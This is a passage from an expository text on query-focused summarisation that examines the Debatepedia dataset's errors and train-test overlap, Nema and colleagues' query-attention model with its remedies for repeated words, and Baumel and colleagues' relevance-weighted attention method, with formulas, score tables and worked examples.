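The website distinguishes arguments for and against, but the triples do not record which kind each passage is. If d is a passage and y its heading, two passages that give opposite answers to the same query q become

$$(q, d_1, y_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (q, d_2, y_2)$$

Only the document differs between the two inputs, so it alone determines which side the summary takes.

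The documents are not always completely one-sided. Nema and colleagues print one, for the query "is marijuana harmless enough to be considered a medicine", that first admits that cannabis has some harmful effects and then argues at length that alcohol and tobacco are worse. The reference summary, "marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and alcohol", omits the admission. Another document concedes that hydrogen is flammable before arguing that it is safer than petrol as a fuel for cars, and its summary mentions only the conclusion.

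In these two cases the summary keeps one side and drops the other, but the side it keeps is the author's, and a good generic summary of so short a passage would probably do the same. A real test of one-sided summarisation would also include a request for a summary supporting the claim that marijuana is harmful. That summary should keep the opening admission and drop the rest of the document. Debatepedia has no such requests, and no reference summaries for scoring the results.

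### Faulty and repeated items

Later papers give different sizes for the collection. Laskar and colleagues (2021) counted 13,573 triples. *Can Large Language Models Fix Data Annotation Errors?* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) gives 13,719. The dataset's online repository divides these into 12,000 for training, 719 for validation (checking a model during its development) and 1,000 for testing. Neither paper explains why its count differs from the original 12,695, and both repeat the original average lengths. Scores from papers that used different versions or divisions of the data may therefore not be strictly comparable.

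Some items contain strange wording. *CQSumDP* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a document about business schools which says that case studies will not make you a leader "if you weren't died one", where the original presumably had "born". The query for this document asks whether an MBA improves leadership skills, but the reference summary begins "PhD will not improve". Laskar and colleagues do not explain how these words got into the data. Under ROUGE, a summary that copied the erroneous "PhD" would match one more word of the reference than an otherwise identical summary that correctly used "MBA".

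Other items have summaries that hardly summarise the document. In one example from the same paper, a passage about what children learn from watching the news has the summary "News". In another, the document only refers the reader to an analysis of an article, and the summary gives the article's authors, title and journal, making it longer than the document. Both summaries would be natural as headings on a web page.

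To remove such cases, Laskar and colleagues discarded every document of fewer than 75 words and every summary of fewer than five, which left 5,914 triples, less than half of the collection. They then had ChatGPT write a new query for each remaining document and summary, because many of the original queries were unrelated to their documents. The new version still has no label for the side.

Overlap between the training and test sets is a more serious problem for comparing scores. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Query-Focused Summarization with Prefix-Merging*, found that about 64% of the summaries in the standard test set also appear in the training set, either exactly or with a difference of fewer than two words. A model can therefore score well by reproducing summaries it memorised in training.

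They measured the effect with BART, a pre-trained encoder-decoder network. Sorting the items alphabetically before dividing them kept similar items together, so that they no longer fell on both sides of the division. BART, trained on the full training set each time, scored as follows:

| Division of the data | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.74 | 43.42 | 57.03 |
| Alphabetical | 24.80 | 8.06 | 22.95 |

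Alphabetical sorting may also explain part of the fall, since it can leave the test set with subjects that are rare in training. But a model trained on only 50 items scored 21.60 on ROUGE-1 with the standard split, close to the full training set's score after the repeated items were removed. Most of BART's gain from thousands of further examples apparently came from memorising particular summaries. Yuan and colleagues question whether Debatepedia is a suitable test of query-focused summarisation, and they left it out of their main results.

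The original experiments may have had a milder form of the same problem. Nema and colleagues split the data in ten different ways, each time using 80% of the documents for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged the scores. They describe splitting the data by document and do not mention keeping each debate together. The two algae passages on land use, which have the same query and nearly the same argument, could therefore have been split between the training and test sets.

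### The two collections compared

| | DUC 2007 | Debatepedia |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | 25 news articles per topic | One short passage of argument, 66 words on average |
| Query | One or more questions that need a detailed answer | Usually a yes/no question, 10 words on average |
| Summary length | Up to 250 words, with four reference summaries | 11 words on average, with one reference summary |
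| Number of items | 45 topics | 12,695 triples (13,573 or 13,719 in later papers) |
| Training data | None of its own; researchers use the topics of 2005 and 2006 | About 80% of the triples in the original paper; 12,000 in the repository |
| Side specified | No | No, though the passage usually takes one |

DUC better tests whether a system can find an answer in a large amount of text, and its human judgements make the results easier to trust, but the two earlier rounds provide only 100 topics for training. Debatepedia has enough examples to train a small network and consists of real arguments, but its documents are so short that there is little to select.

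The Debatepedia website could support a harder test. *MODS* describes DebateQFS, a newer collection of 183 sets of about ten documents from the site. Each set has a yes/no question that its documents answer in different ways. The task is to write a balanced summary that covers both answers. If the task were instead to support one answer, a system would have to choose which documents to use.

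## Attending to the query: the first neural model for Debatepedia

Nema and colleagues built the Debatepedia collection to train and test their own summariser, which they presented in 2017 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The model is now mainly of historical interest, because transformers have replaced networks of its kind. But it is small enough to write out in full, so readers can see exactly where the query enters the calculation and what it can change there.

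### Reading the query and the document

The model has one encoder for the query and another for the document. Both are recurrent networks, which go through a text one word at a time and keep a running state, a vector that changes with each word. If x_i^q is the i-th word of the query and x_i^d the i-th word of the document, the states are

$$h_i^q = \text{GRU}_q(h_{i-1}^q,\; e(x_i^q)) \qquad\qquad h_i^d = \text{GRU}_d(h_{i-1}^d,\; e(x_i^d))$$

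Here h_i^q is the state after i words of the query, h_i^d is the state after i words of the document, and e(x) is the embedding of the word x, a vector that represents the word regardless of its context. Nema and colleagues started from GloVe, a public set of embeddings based on which words tend to occur together, and adjusted them during training.

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, the rule that combines the old state with the new word. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Distraction-Based Neural Networks for Document Summarization*, write out the rule for their own summariser, and it can be rearranged as

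$$h_i = h_{i-1} + u_i \odot (\tilde{h}_i - h_{i-1})$$

The network computes a proposed new state, the vector h̃_i, from the new word and the old state. The gate u_i is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position in the state, and ⊙ means multiplying position by position. Each position keeps its old value if the gate is near 0 and takes the proposed value if the gate is near 1. The network learns to set the gate during training, so it can, for example, retain the subject of a sentence while it reads the words that follow.

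Nema and colleagues' encoders read only from left to right. Their document on cannabis opens with a concession about "some harmful effects", and the encoder's state at "effects" cannot reflect the later comparison with alcohol. Chen and colleagues used an encoder that read in both directions and found it consistently better.

### From the query to the next word

The decoder is a third GRU. At step t it updates its state s_t from its previous state, the word it has just written and the previous context vector:

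$$s_t = \text{GRU}_{dec}(s_{t-1},\; z_t) \qquad\qquad z_t = [e(y_{t-1}),\, d_{t-1}]$$

y_{t-1} is the previous output word, d_{t-1} is the previous context vector, and z_t is the word's embedding concatenated with that context vector.

The decoder then gives each word of the query a weight:

$$a_{t,i}^q = v_q^{\top} \tanh(W_q s_t + U_q h_i^q) \qquad \alpha_{t,i}^q = \frac{\exp(a_{t,i}^q)}{\exp(a_{t,1}^q) + \cdots + \exp(a_{t,k}^q)} \qquad q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_{t,i}^q\, h_i^q$$

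The first formula gives query word i a score, a_{t,i}^q. The matrices W_q and U_q convert the decoder's state and the word's vector to the same length so that they can be added. Then tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the vector v_q combines the results into a single score. Training sets the values in W_q, U_q and v_q, which then stay the same for every text. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores for all k query words into positive weights α that add up to one. The query vector q_t is the weighted sum of the query words' vectors.

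Because s_t changes with every word of the summary, q_t changes too. For the query "Does algae biofuel take up too much land?", the weight might be on "algae" while the decoder writes the subject of the sentence and on "land" when it writes about acreage.

The weights for the document's n words come from the same kind of formula with one more term, Zq_t:

$$a_{t,i}^d = v_d^{\top} \tanh(W_d s_t + U_d h_i^d + Z q_t) \qquad \alpha_{t,i}^d = \frac{\exp(a_{t,i}^d)}{\exp(a_{t,1}^d) + \cdots + \exp(a_{t,n}^d)} \qquad d_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}^d\, h_i^d$$

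Z is another learned matrix, which converts the query vector to the right length. W_d, U_d and v_d do the same work as their counterparts for the query. The weighted sum d_t is the context vector, and the decoder uses it to choose the next word:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}(W_o (W_{dec}\, s_t + V_{dec}\, d_t))$$

The vector p_t contains a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and W_o, W_dec and V_dec are learned matrices. At each step, the model outputs the most probable word.

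The query vector does not appear in this last formula. The query influences the summary only by shifting weight among the document's words, and the decoder cannot copy words directly from the query.

Even that influence depends on tanh. The term Zq_t is the same for every word in the document, so without tanh it would add the same amount to every score, and softmax would cancel it out. An invented example with single numbers in place of vectors shows the effect of tanh. Suppose the decoder's state contributes nothing, v_d is 3, and U_d h_i^d is 0 for the word "acre" and 2 for "sunlight".

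| Document word | Score without the query | Weight | Score with a query term of 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acre | 3 × tanh(0) = 0 | 0.05 | 3 × tanh(2) = 2.89 | 0.47 |
| sunlight | 3 × tanh(2) = 2.89 | 0.95 | 3 × tanh(4) = 3.00 | 0.53 |

The query raises the weight of "acre" because the score for "sunlight" was already close to its maximum. Real vectors have hundreds of positions, so training can find query terms that favour particular words in the document.

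### Repeated words and their remedy

Encoder-decoder networks trained on Debatepedia often produced the same word twice in a row. The output about euthanasia contained "life life". The output for "Is gay marriage a civil right?" was "gay marriage is a appropriate right right", where the reference summary calls gay marriage "a fundamental equal right".

Nema and colleagues suggested that the decoder repeats words when successive context vectors are too similar, since it is likely to produce the same word when given nearly the same input. They tested this indirectly, by forcing the vectors to be less similar and checking whether the summaries improved. They did not measure how similar the vectors were.

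Their simplest remedy, called D1, removes from the current context vector whatever points in the same direction as the previous one:

$$d'_t = d_t - \frac{d_t^{\top} d'_{t-1}}{d'^{\top}_{t-1} d'_{t-1}}\; d'_{t-1}$$

The decoder uses d'_t in place of d_t. The top of the fraction is the dot product of the current and previous vectors, found by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. The bottom is the dot product of the previous vector with itself. If the previous vector is (1, 0) and the current one is (0.9, 0.4), the top is 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9 and the bottom is 1. The decoder therefore receives (0.9, 0.4) − 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.4), which is at right angles to the previous vector.

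The new vector is less than half as long as the original and keeps only the smaller part of its content. If two successive words of the summary depend on the same part of the document, the decoder has to generate the second from the little that remains.

The gated version, SD1 (the S stands for "soft"), multiplies the amount subtracted by a gate that the network computes at each step. With a gate of 0.5, the example gives (0.9, 0.4) − 0.5 × 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.45, 0.4). Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, shows the effect:

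| Gate | Vector passed to the decoder | Similarity to the previous vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing subtracted) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | (0.45, 0.4) | 0.75 |
| 1 (as in D1) | (0, 0.4) | 0 |

SD1 computes the gate as γ_t = W_g d_{t-1} + b_g, where W_g and b_g are learned. This formula does not restrict the gate to values between 0 and 1, and a negative value would make the two vectors more alike.

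D1 and SD1 compare the current vector only with the one before it. If the third context vector in the example were (1, 0) again, D1 would leave it unchanged, because it is orthogonal to (0, 0.4). The decoder can therefore repeat a word after writing a different one. This is useful when a sentence needs the word twice, but it also allows some faulty repetitions.

D2 and SD2 take the earlier steps into account with an LSTM (long short-term memory) cell, a relative of the GRU that has a separate memory vector, c_t:

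$$c_t = i_t \odot \hat{c}_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

The cell computes the new content ĉ_t from the current context vector and its own last output. The gates i_t and f_t control how much new content enters the memory and how much of the old memory remains. Since c_{t-1} is a blend of everything the cell has received so far, subtracting along it removes what the present step shares with that history:

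$$c_t^{diverse} = c_t - g_t\, \frac{c_t^{\top} c_{t-1}}{c_{t-1}^{\top} c_{t-1}}\; c_{t-1}$$

D2 subtracts the full amount, so its g_t is always 1. SD2 learns g_t, this time with a function that does keep it between 0 and 1. The cell then applies tanh and an output gate to the result and passes the output to the decoder in place of d_t.

*Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes several remedies that other researchers were developing for the same fault in this period. Temporal attention records past attention weights so that the decoder does not return to the same parts of the source, while intra-decoder attention lets the decoder look back at the summary words it has already generated.

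Nema and colleagues compared their model with two versions of Chen and colleagues' method. The first, M1, takes the current context vector and subtracts the sum of all earlier ones, scaled by learned numbers. The second, M2, also lowers a document word's attention score according to the weight that word has already received.

### Scores and repetitions

Nema and colleagues tested every variant on the same ten splits of the data and used the validation items to choose settings such as the size of the GRU state. The table shows average ROUGE recall and, for five of the models, the average number of outputs with repeated words, out of 1,268 test items.

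| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Outputs with repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document only, no query | 13.73 | 2.06 | 12.84 | |
| With a query encoder | 20.87 | 3.39 | 19.38 | |
| With query attention | 29.28 | 10.24 | 28.21 | 498 |
| B1: LSTM cell, nothing subtracted | 23.18 | 6.46 | 22.03 | |
| M1: earlier context vectors subtracted | 33.06 | 13.35 | 32.17 | |
| M2: earlier attention weights subtracted too | 18.42 | 4.47 | 17.45 | |
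| D1: previous vector, full subtraction | 33.85 | 13.65 | 32.99 | 191 |
| SD1: previous vector, gated | 31.36 | 11.23 | 30.50 | 352 |
| D2: LSTM cell, full subtraction | 38.12 | 16.76 | 37.31 | 179 |
| SD2: LSTM cell, gated | 41.26 | 18.75 | 40.43 | 344 |

Adding a query encoder raised ROUGE-1 by 7 points, which Nema and colleagues attributed to keywords in the query that help to focus the summary. Adding query attention raised it by another 8, and they concluded that the model had learned to focus on the relevant parts of the query at each step. They inferred this from the scores and did not show the attention weights. Keywords may have helped this network especially, because it had to learn to summarise from only about 10,000 short examples. Laskar and colleagues later found that removing the query made hardly any difference to a model that had already learned to summarise from a larger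 collection.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 28 ROUGE-L points over a plain encoder-decoder. That figure compares SD2 with a model that never receives the query, so it combines the effects of the query and the remedy for repetition. SD2 gained 12 points over the query-attention model.

The result for B1 supports the idea behind the remedy. B1 has the same LSTM cell as D2 but leaves out the subtraction, and it scored 6 points lower on ROUGE-1 than query attention alone. Adding the subtraction raised the score by 15 points, so the improvement did not come from the extra memory. The gap between D1 and SD1 is only 2.5 points and is harder to interpret, because the paper does not report how much the scores varied between splits.

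M2 did worse than the model with only a query encoder. Nema and colleagues thought that constraining both the context vectors and the attention weights was too aggressive, though they said this needed further investigation. Document length may also matter. Chen and colleagues designed their method to move a summariser through long news articles, averaging 775 words in their main training set, and found it helped most with long inputs. A Debatepedia passage is far shorter and usually makes one point, so the summary may need the same few words more than once.

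SD2 had the best ROUGE score and repeated words in 27% of its outputs, compared with 39% for query attention. D2 repeated words in only 14% of its outputs but scored 3 points lower than SD2 on ROUGE-1. Full subtraction seems to suppress repetition more reliably, at the risk of removing content needed to generate the next word.

The counts also include legitimate repetitions. One reference summary is "animals should be treated as we would want to be treated", and an output that matched it exactly would count as repetitive. Nema and colleagues do not report a count for the reference summaries, so it is unclear how much of SD2's 27% is unwanted repetition.

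The subtraction made less difference in a later project. *Generating Descriptions from Structured Data Using a Bifocal Attention Mechanism* (Nema, Shetty and colleagues, 2018) used a similar gated subtraction to write one-sentence biographies from tables of facts. It was meant to keep the model from returning to a field, such as a person's occupations, after finishing it. On a collection of about 728,000 biographies, the subtraction raised BLEU, another score based on shared word sequences, from 41.22 to 42.03. BLEU is on a different scale from the earlier score, but repetition was probably a smaller problem in a network with so many more training examples.

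Later language models have also repeated themselves. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), the problem eased as models grew and their instruction data improved, then returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. The cause is still disputed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, one based on repetition in the training text and the other on a property of the trained network. Nema and colleagues' diagnosis belongs to the second family, although it concerns a context vector from a separate encoder, which today's large language models do not have.

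### The summaries on cannabis and hydrogen cars

Nema and colleagues print the outputs of five models for the passages on cannabis and hydrogen. The query for the hydrogen passage is whether hydrogen fuel cell vehicles are safe.

| Model | Cannabis | Hydrogen cars |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and alcohol | hydrogen in cars is less dangerous than gasoline |
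| Query attention | marijuana is no the drug drug for tobacco and tobacco | hydrogen is hydrogen hydrogen hydrogen fuel energy |
| D1 | marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and tobacco | hydrogen in cars is less natural than gasoline |
| SD1 | marijuana is more for evidence than tobacco and health | hydrogen in cars is reduce risk than fuel |
| D2 | marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and use | hydrogen in waste is less effective than gasoline |
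| SD2 | marijuana is no more harmful than tobacco and alcohol | hydrogen in cars is less dangerous than gasoline |

The query-attention model found the subject of each passage but not the argument. SD2 matched both references word for word, including the comparison each argument depends on. D1 produced "tobacco and tobacco", which a rule that compares only neighbouring steps does not prevent, because "and" separates the repeated words. D2 avoided the repetition, but its "tobacco and use" is no better as a summary.

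In the hydrogen summaries, a single wrong word changes the argument. The passage is a defence of hydrogen cars on safety grounds, but D1's "less natural" and D2's "less effective" replace that defence with criticisms that are not in the passage. A debater who relied on D2's summary would expect evidence against hydrogen cars and find a passage in their favour.

ROUGE hardly penalises these errors. D2's output contains six of the reference's eight words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.75. SD1's ungrammatical "reduce risk than fuel" is closer to the passage's meaning, but it contains only five of the words and scores 0.63. Leaving "no" out of the cannabis summary would reverse the argument, but the penalty would be one word out of nine, the same as D1 received for writing "tobacco" twice.

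SD2's perfect hydrogen summary is also less impressive than it looks. Five of its eight words ("in", "cars", "less", "dangerous" and "than") appear in neither the passage nor the query. A network can learn to reword a text, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if rewording produced the contributor's exact heading. More probably, the training data contained the same heading or one very like it. Yuan and colleagues found many such duplicates in the later standard split, and Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *QuerySum*, also report a serious leak between Debatepedia's training and test data. D1's output for the same passage has seven of the eight words in the right places, as if the model had memorised all of the heading except one word and put "natural" there instead.

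### No variable for a side

The model computes states for the words it reads, weights for those words, a query vector, a context vector and probabilities for the next word. None of these represents whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. The query can change the weights, but the formulas do not distinguish between words that matter because they support the query and words that matter because they contradict it.

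The claim "hydrogen cars are safe" calls for the hydrogen passage's explanation of why hydrogen is safer than gasoline, while "hydrogen cars are unsafe" calls for its admission that hydrogen is flammable. But the claims differ by only one word, and GloVe probably gives "safe" and "unsafe" fairly similar vectors because opposites tend to occur in similar contexts. The two claims would therefore produce similar query vectors and similar weights at the start of training.

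Training could in principle teach the network to distinguish the two claims, since the matrices U_q and Z can magnify a small difference between query words. But this would require examples that pair the same document with each claim and a different summary for each, and Debatepedia has none.

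## Adding query relevance to a summariser trained without queries

The three DUC rounds described above provide only 145 topics, far too few to train a network like Nema and colleagues'. Baumel and colleagues therefore took a network already trained to summarise news and added the query afterwards. Their 2018 method, Relevance Sensitive Attention for query-focused summarisation (RSA-QFS), leaves the network's parameters unchanged and adjusts only how much attention each source word receives as the network generates the summary.

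They reasoned that a network trained on generic summaries has already learned to condense and reword a few sentences, which is useful whatever the query. A separate, much simpler program can then measure how relevant each sentence is.

### The news summariser

The network is the pointer-generator that See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, trained on the CNN/Daily Mail collection. It has an encoder, a decoder and attention, as Nema and colleagues' model does, but it can also copy words directly from the source. The probability that the next word is w is

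$$P(w) = p_{gen}\, P_{vocab}(w) + (1 - p_{gen}) \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i^t$$

P_vocab(w) is the probability of w according to the decoder, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. a_i^t is the attention weight of the i-th source word at step t, and the sum covers every place where w occurs in the source. The network computes p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, at each step to balance the two parts.

On test articles p_gen averaged 0.17, so copying supplied most of the probability. If p_gen is 0.17 and "birth" occurs once in the source with an attention weight of 0.72, copying alone gives it a probability of 0.83 × 0.72 = 0.60. A change in attention can therefore directly change which words the network writes. In Nema and colleagues' model, the query could influence the output only through the context vector.

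See and colleagues found that the network copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article. It made many of the others by cutting a sentence short or joining fragments. This keeps much of the source's wording, but a cut can remove a condition the author attached to a statement.

### Multiplying attention by relevance

Before the change, the network gives source word i a raw score at step t and turns the scores into weights with softmax:

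$$e_i^t = v^{\top} \tanh(W_h h_i + W_s s_t + b_{attn}) \qquad\qquad a^t = \text{softmax}(e^t)$$

Here h_i is the encoder's vector for the word and s_t is the decoder's state. Training has already set v, W_h, W_s and b_attn. RSA-QFS adds one multiplication before the softmax:

$$\hat{e}_i^t = Rel_i \times e_i^t \qquad\qquad a^t = \text{softmax}(\hat{e}^t)$$

Rel_i is the relevance of the sentence that contains word i, so all the words in a sentence have the same value. A program calculates these values before the network starts generating the summary, and they don't change during generation. The network never receives the query itself.

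Baumel and colleagues compared three measures of relevance:

- **Shared words** counts the words that the query and the sentence have in common.
- **TF-IDF** represents each text as a list of word weights and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A word's weight is usually its number of occurrences multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more.
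- **word2vec** adds up ready-made word vectors, learned from Google News, for each text and takes the cosine similarity of the two sums. It can match words with related meanings, such as "fares" and "tickets".

For such texts, cosine similarity normally lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying the raw scores by such small numbers brings them closer together. Softmax then spreads attention too evenly for the network to focus on a few words. Baumel and colleagues multiplied the similarities by 10 to prevent this and report that the scaling had a significant effect on ROUGE.

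An invented example shows the difference. The query is about falling birth rates, and the three source words come from different sentences of an article on factory automation.

| Word | Raw score | Relevance (0–1) | Original weight | Weight with relevance from 0 to 1 | Weight with relevance from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots | 2 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| factory | 1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
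| birth | 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

On the smaller scale, the new scores are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. "Birth" now has the highest weight, but "factory" has also gained, although its sentence is the least relevant. On the larger scale the scores are 4, 1 and 5, and "birth" receives most of the attention:

$$\frac{e^5}{e^4 + e^1 + e^5} = \frac{148.4}{54.6 + 2.7 + 148.4} = 0.72$$

Baumel and colleagues give a real example on a similar subject. The query is about where birth rates are declining, why, and with what effects. Without the change, the network produced a summary about a Japanese factory where robots make robots. After the change, the summary attributed a labour shortage to a declining birth rate and "a more affluent and highly educated society". The labour shortage is the kind of effect the query is about, but the summary does not name a country and makes the same point twice.

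### Negative scores and zero relevance

The multiplication has the intended effect only if the raw scores are positive, which the original network does not guarantee. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so training does not favour positive scores over negative ones with the same differences. In the example, subtracting 3 from each raw score gives −1, −2 and −2 but leaves the original weights at 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

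Multiplying the two sets by the same relevance values gives very different results:

| Word | Relevance (0–10) | Weight from scores 2, 1, 1 | Weight from scores −1, −2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots | 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| factory | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| birth | 5 | 0.72 | 0.0002 |

When scores are negative, the published formula gives the most relevant word almost no weight, because its new score is 5 × (−2) = −10. Baumel and colleagues do not report how often raw scores were negative. Their improved ROUGE results suggest that the multiplication usually helped, but an average could hide many steps at which it hurt.

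A word with zero relevance still receives some weight, because its new score is 0 and e^0 is 1. One such word hardly matters, but an article may have hundreds. If 300 words have zero relevance and one relevant word has a new score of 5, the irrelevant words together receive 300/(300 + e^5), or about 67%, of the attention. A word is excluded completely only if its score is minus infinity.

Adding relevance to the raw score avoids the problem with signs. Su, Yu and Fung (2021), in *Improve Query Focused Abstractive Summarization by Incorporating Answer Relevance*, did this in a later summariser, with a question-answering model supplying a relevance value for each word. Because

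$$e^{\,s + r} = e^{\,s} \times e^{\,r}$$

a higher relevance r always raises a word's weight relative to the others, whether its raw score s is positive or negative. Adding 2, 1 and 5 in the example gives "birth" a weight of 0.87 with either set of raw scores.

Current methods for steering large language models use the same principle. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) add a constant to the attention scores of the user's instructions. They warn that too large a constant makes the model neglect the rest of the prompt. *HAS* (2026), a video summariser, also uses addition, and it keeps the scores of less important frames from falling to minus infinity so that those frames can still contribute. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, changing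 the vectors from which a transformer calculates its attention scores, because fast implementations of attention do not store the full table of scores for later editing.

### From one article to 25

See and colleagues' network reads one article and writes a short summary, about 100 words by Baumel and colleagues' estimate, whereas a DUC 2007 topic has 25 articles and a limit of 250 words. Baumel and colleagues used a simple loop to cover the difference:

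1. Sort the articles by their TF-IDF similarity to the query, with the most similar first.
2. Summarise the first article with RSA-QFS, using shared words as the measure of relevance.
3. Take the sentences of this summary in order. If the next sentence would bring the total above 250 words, stop.
4. Otherwise add the sentence, unless more than half of its words are already in the combined summary.
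5. After the last sentence, go on to the next article.

At about 100 words per article, three articles can fill the summary, so most of the 25 may contribute nothing. The order of steps 3 and 4 can also waste space. Suppose the combined summary has 240 words and the next sentence is a 15-word repetition. The loop stops there, although step 4 would have dropped that sentence and the one after it might have been a new eight-word sentence that fit.

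The test for repetition is a particular problem with arguments, because a denial often reuses the words of the statement it denies. If the summary already contains "Free buses reduce car traffic in the city", it has eight of the ten words in "Free buses do not reduce car traffic in the city". The loop would drop the second sentence as a repetition, so the reader would see only the statement from whichever article was sorted first.

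The test does remove real repetitions, which RSA-QFS makes more common. See and colleagues' model guards against repetition with coverage, which adjusts each source word's raw score according to the attention the word has already received, much as Chen and colleagues' M2 does. Baumel and colleagues noticed that their change interfered with coverage and that some single-article summaries repeated sentences. A likely reason is that multiplying by a high relevance can outweigh the reduction for words already covered. See and colleagues had a related problem with temporal attention, which divides attention by its past values. They found it too destructive and concluded that it was better to give the attention mechanism more information than to override its output.

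### Filtering against reweighting

A simpler way to use a query is to delete the less relevant sentences and summarise what remains. Baumel and colleagues tested this by keeping the half of each article's sentences that shared the most words with the query, in their original order. They expected it to work badly because the network had trained on complete articles. With reweighting, the encoder still reads the whole article, so the vector for a word in a relevant sentence can reflect the irrelevant sentences around it.

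For this comparison they summarised only the longest article in each topic. The table shows ROUGE-1.

| Method | DUC 2005 | DUC 2006 | DUC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query ignored | 12.11 | 14.76 | 15.33 |
| Filtering by shared words | 12.09 | 14.71 | 16.23 |
| Reweighting by shared words | 12.65 | 16.34 | 17.80 |
| Reweighting by word2vec | 12.44 | 15.80 | 17.55 |
| Reweighting by TF-IDF | 11.84 | 13.93 | 14.71 |

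All the scores are low because the reference summaries cover the whole set of articles and are much longer than the network's output. In 2005 and 2006, filtering was no better than ignoring the query. Reweighting by shared words beat filtering in all three years, and the differences were statistically significant on every ROUGE measure except ROUGE-2 in 2005.

The filter treats every sentence it keeps as equally relevant, while reweighting distinguishes between them. Baumel and colleagues report only one cutoff for the filter, and a different one, such as keeping a quarter of the sentences, might have given a different result. See and colleagues cut each article to its first 400 tokens, and Baumel and colleagues do not say whether they kept this limit. If they did, filtering would bring later sentences within the limit, but reweighting could not recover relevant sentences beyond it.

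The simplest measure of relevance did best. Baumel and colleagues suggest that DUC queries are wordy enough to leave word2vec little to add by matching related words. TF-IDF did worse than ignoring the query in all three years. They attribute this to the ROUGE settings, which gave credit for very common words that TF-IDF plays down. Another possible reason is that they calculated TF-IDF within each topic's own set of articles. For example, "birth" may occur in all 25 articles of a set about birth rates. Its inverse document frequency would then be log(25/25), which is 0, so the query's most important word would have no weight.

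### Results on complete topics

With the loop, Baumel and colleagues could compare RSA-QFS with the Cross Entropy Summarizer (CES), an extractive system that had the best published ROUGE scores on these collections. CES searches for a set of sentences that is highly relevant to the query and fits within the length limit. The results for DUC 2007 were:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-SU4 |
|---|---|---|---|
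| CES | 45.43 | 12.02 | 17.50 |
| RSA-QFS, relevance from the query | 43.92 | 10.13 | 18.54 |
| RSA-QFS, relevance from the reference summaries | 47.91 | 12.77 | 21.37 |

Although its network had never trained on a query, RSA-QFS performed respectably against CES. It scored 1.5 points lower on ROUGE-1 and 1.9 lower on ROUGE-2, but higher on ROUGE-SU4. The pattern was the same on the 2005 and 2006 topics.

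For the last row, Baumel and colleagues measured each sentence's relevance by comparing it with the human-written reference summaries instead of the query. Real users wouldn't have these summaries, but the test was meant to find out how much RSA-QFS could improve if only the relevance measure were better. The gain of 4 points on ROUGE-1 indicates that counting words shared with the query was a major limitation.

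Baumel and colleagues call this figure a theoretical upper bound, but it probably exaggerates how much a better relevance measure could help. This version chose sentences by how many words they shared with the reference summaries, which ROUGE also measures. A measure that chose equally useful sentences with different wording would raise the ROUGE score less. The figure also does not show that RSA-QFS is better than CES, because CES had no access to the references.

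Baumel and colleagues judged the summaries' readability themselves rather than asking independent judges to compare them. They found the single-article summaries as readable as the original network's, but the sentences in the combined summaries did not fit together well. About a third of the sentences in the DUC 2007 summaries were exact copies from the source. The rest contained few new content words, and the researchers thought the summaries still felt "very literal". A debater would therefore have to check each sentence against the source before quoting it, because the output does not show which sentences are exact copies and which have been altered.

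### Recall on Debatepedia

On Debatepedia, Baumel and colleagues compared the method with SD2, Nema and colleagues' best model.

| ROUGE recall | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD2, trained on Debatepedia | 41.26 | 18.75 | 40.43 |
| RSA-QFS, not trained on it | 53.09 | 16.10 | 46.18 |

RSA-QFS leads on ROUGE-1 mostly because its summaries are ten times longer than required. The average reference is 11 words, so summaries ten times that length would be 110 words, longer than the average source passage of 66. At that length, a recall of 53% implies a precision of about 5% and an F1 of about 10%. Even with the extra words, RSA-QFS matched fewer of the reference's word pairs than SD2 did.

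Later papers did not always repeat Baumel and colleagues' warning about length. Su and colleagues reprint the recall figures for both systems in a table labelled ROUGE-F1, next to the scores of their own models. This makes RSA-QFS look like a strong competitor, although its F1 was probably far below every other score in the table.

### What word overlap does to a claim

The passage on free buses shows that counting shared words is a poor way to tell support for a claim from opposition to it. The table shows how many words each sentence shares exactly with the claim "Cities should make their buses free."

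| Sentence (shortened) | Side | Words shared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Free buses would help people who cannot afford a car | For | 2 |
| Passenger numbers rose by a third in one city | For | 0 |
| Most new passengers used to walk or cycle | Against | 0 |
| Free travel costs the city its fare income | Against | 2 |
| Free buses are worth trying where fares bring in little money | For, with a condition | 3 |
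| Elsewhere, more frequent services would do more good | Against | 0 |

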